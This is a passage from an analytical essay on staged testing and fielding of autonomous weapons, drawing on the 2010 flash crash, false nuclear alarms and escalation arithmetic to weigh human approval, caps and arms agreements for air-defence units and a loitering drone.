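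Russia seems to have gone further. In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to investigators cited in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, people sent the drone to the area and its software then picked the precise target, most likely propane tanks. The headline therefore overstates the AI's role, but the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The CSIS study had found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets by itself. It is unclear whether the strike was a wrong engagement, because outsiders don't know what the operators wanted to hit. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human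 targeting completely.

The United States has also relaxed precautions under pressure, as when Patriot crews used automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War despite Army guidance. Scharre accepts that a country fighting for its existence may logically take bigger risks than others.

A force can prepare for this by writing a wartime version of its plan that shortens the trials but keeps the limits on harm. For instance, the air-defence force might skip the two small live stages and field all 60 units straight after shadow running, but still require crews to approve each attack. Permission to use the wartime version should also expire on a fixed date. ARI warns that the conditions for human control become harder to restore as commitments to buy autonomous weapons deepen.

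### What happened in the flash crash

Opposing automated systems can also interact in ways that neither side has tested. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's computer program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to Scharre, the program ignored price and time, and completed the sale in 20 minutes when it would normally have taken several hours.

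*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American futures and share market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is quoted in Mother Jones (2010). It reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, as the price fell rapidly. All the "fundamental" sellers, which excludes short-term traders, together sold more than 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and drove the price down further.

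At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could go through (IFM, 2011). Some buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. So the pause worked even though nobody had corrected the program that the regulators blamed.

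The fund manager could have tested that program alone many times without seeing a crash, because the fall depended on how other firms' programs reacted. Weapons that return fire could interact in a similar way. Suppose one side's weapons fire *a* shots for every shot they detect, and the other side's fire *b*. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of shots by

**a × b**

If both sides fire two shots for each one they detect, a single false detection leads to four shots after one exchange and 1,024 after five. If one side instead averages 0.5 shots per detected shot (*a*) and the other averages 1.5 (*b*), the product of *a* and *b* is 0.75 and the shooting dies out. Each side can measure its own number in trials, but neither can test the product. This is only a sketch, because real forces would run out of ammunition or change their orders. It does suggest that one side can do a lot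 by itself to stop the shooting. If it keeps *a* at 0.5, the shooting dies out unless the other side fires at least two shots for each one it detects.

After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too far. Scharre reports a handful of these pauses on an average trading day and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. They work because an exchange can impose them on everyone at once. An army can pause only its own weapons, which is why Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war".

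### When nobody can undo the first failure

Unlike a mistaken trade, which an exchange can cancel, an attack that starts a war cannot be undone. Scharre gives the example of an autonomous drone that destroys a real enemy radar during a crisis, which could happen on the drone's first day in service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border-patrol weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Limiting deployment to two units gives little protection against such failures, because one unit is enough to start a war.

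Suppose one wrong engagement in 100 would start a war. Sixty air-defence units that exactly met their requirement would make about 44 wrong engagements in 20 years, which gives a 35 percent chance of such a war. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, their error rate would have to be about 44 times lower. By the rule of three, all 60 units would have to operate for about 60 years without a wrong engagement to demonstrate that rate.

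Danzig compares the danger to 1914, when railways and mobilisation plans put governments under pressure to strike first. The Kaiser asked if Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals said no because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Automated weapons could similarly leave leaders with very little time to reconsider.

One in 100 may be too pessimistic, however. The United States and Iran did not go to all-out war after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Several false warnings of nuclear attack also ended harmlessly because people checked them. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer made American officers think a Soviet attack had begun, until early-warning radars showed otherwise. The next year a faulty chip produced a warning of 2,200 missiles. President Carter's national security adviser was about to tell him about it when officers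 found the mistake.

These cases are good evidence for keeping people between a machine's mistake and a government's response, but they offer little support for staging. A staged plan can keep the weapon away from tense borders at first. That limit would probably have to remain after the trial, because a border may be just as tense then.

### Three questions before relying on stages

In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Danzig doubted that testing could settle how safe such technologies are. He expected the American military to lose control of some of what it creates, through accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions, and thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk. Superior weapons don't prevent these accidents, even if they deter attacks. He also thought that keeping humans in the loop had little benefit, and that the benefit was declining. That seems too sweeping for air defence,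 where requiring a person's approval can keep one wrong launch from being followed by another, and a force can measure how many errors its crews catch. But his advice to design systems whose failures do less harm, and to plan for coping with those failures, is useful even when the failure rate is unknown.

A force can therefore ask three questions that don't require an exact failure rate:

1. Would the worst plausible first failure be tolerable?
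2. Do the stages resemble real use, including an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon?
3. Can someone stop the weapon before the damage becomes intolerable?

If every answer is yes, stages are probably enough, provided that monitoring continues. Otherwise the force needs at least one further measure.

| Further measure | If the first failure is intolerable | If the stages don't resemble use | If nobody can stop it in time | Main cost |
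|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap on numbers, ammunition or area | Helps if a smaller failure would be tolerable | Limits harm from unknown faults | Limits total harm | Weaker defence |
| Permanent human approval | Helps if people know something the software doesn't | Helps on the same condition | Helps if the link works | Slower in large attacks |
| Different software across units | Little help if one attack is enough | Limits how many units share a fault | Limits how many fail together | Much more testing |
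| Agreements between states | May prevent escalation | Little help | May help both sides stop | Hard to verify |
| Not fielding | Removes the risk | Removes the risk | Removes the risk | Loss of the weapon's protection |

Thibeau would vary how much human approval is required with the surroundings, using the three weapons control statuses that American air-defence crews already use. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any target they have not identified as friendly. He would allow autonomous weapons the less restrictive statuses in a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait but require human approval of each attack in central Tehran.

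Weapons control statuses make responsibility clear, because a named commander chooses the status, but they don't reveal unknown faults in the weapon. The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado was firing in self-defence, which even weapons hold, the most restrictive status, allows.

Running different software on different units limits the harm from a single fault, but the software takes longer to verify. Suppose 60 air-defence units fire in bursts of four. If all 60 ran the same program, a fault could cause up to 240 wrong engagements. If three separately written programs each ran on 20 units, a fault in one program could cause at most 80. But there would be only a third as much evidence per day about each program, so proving that all three met the requirement would take 1,500 days instead of 500. The programs might also fail on the same difficult cases.

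Agreements between states on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under a nuclear treaty could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show what a weapon's software will do. Arms Control Association's *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* also notes that software leaves nothing physical to track. States could more easily check limits on where autonomous weapons operate or how many there are.

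Danzig wanted rivals to agree on how to report accidents and on joint contingency plans, and Fujimoto and Benz favour greater openness about military AI. Either might help after a wrong engagement, but only if the other side believes the explanation. During the false alarm of 1983, Soviet leaders could have used a hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched missiles, but Scharre points out that they would have had no reason to trust the answer.

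Perrow advises weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of an alternative, and giving up systems whose risk is too great. This advice is hardest to accept when a rival may field the weapon anyway, but a rival's unsafe weapon doesn't make one's own any safer. Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of an AI race could push every country to field unsafe systems that endanger it as much as its opponents.

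### Two weapons compared

For the air-defence system, the answers change between stages. Through stage three, crews approve each attack and the units stay away from civil air corridors. There could be up to 60 wrong engagements, but only if every crew approved one during the same failure. A force at war could reasonably accept that risk. Shadow running and exercises resemble ordinary nights fairly well, and crews beside the launchers can stop them from firing. Stages are therefore probably enough to justify fielding all 60 units with human approval. Near a busy airport, the first failure could shoot down an airliner, so the limit on where the units operate should be permanent.

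Automatic fire is harder to justify. No stage can fully reproduce a saturation attack by an enemy who is also jamming IFF, and in stage five a shared fault could cause up to 240 wrong engagements. The force could make stage four permanent and allow automatic bursts from no more than ten units at a time, so that a shared fault could cause at most 90. Commanders could move that permission to whichever units were under the heaviest attack. If more than ten units faced saturation attacks at once, the force would have to accept either more missile hits or the risk of more than 90 wrong engagements, and it should decide which before a war.

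A hypothetical drone flies for 12 hours without a radio link, searches for mobile missile launchers and carries four missiles. In a crisis before any fighting, the answer to all three questions is no. Its first attack could start the war, flights over a test range reveal little about an enemy's decoys, and nobody can call it back. The force might also learn little from early missions, because a drone that crashes loses its records and one that returns may have recorded a lorry as a missile launcher.

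If the drone could send pictures to a nearby crewed aircraft, human approval would remove much of the danger, but the drone would then no longer be out of contact. Different software wouldn't prevent the first wrong attack. Without a link, Perrow's advice is right for this role, and the force should not field the drone.

In a war already under way, over an area clear of civilians and friendly forces, the first failure might be tolerable. Fifty of these drones could still make 200 wrong attacks in a night before anyone examined the results. Sending only ten drones, with one missile each, would limit the number to ten. A timer could also disarm any drone that stayed out too long. The designers of Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's nuclear programme, similarly set it to shut down after a certain time. These limits would have to be permanent, because nobody could call a drone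 back, however many missions had succeeded.
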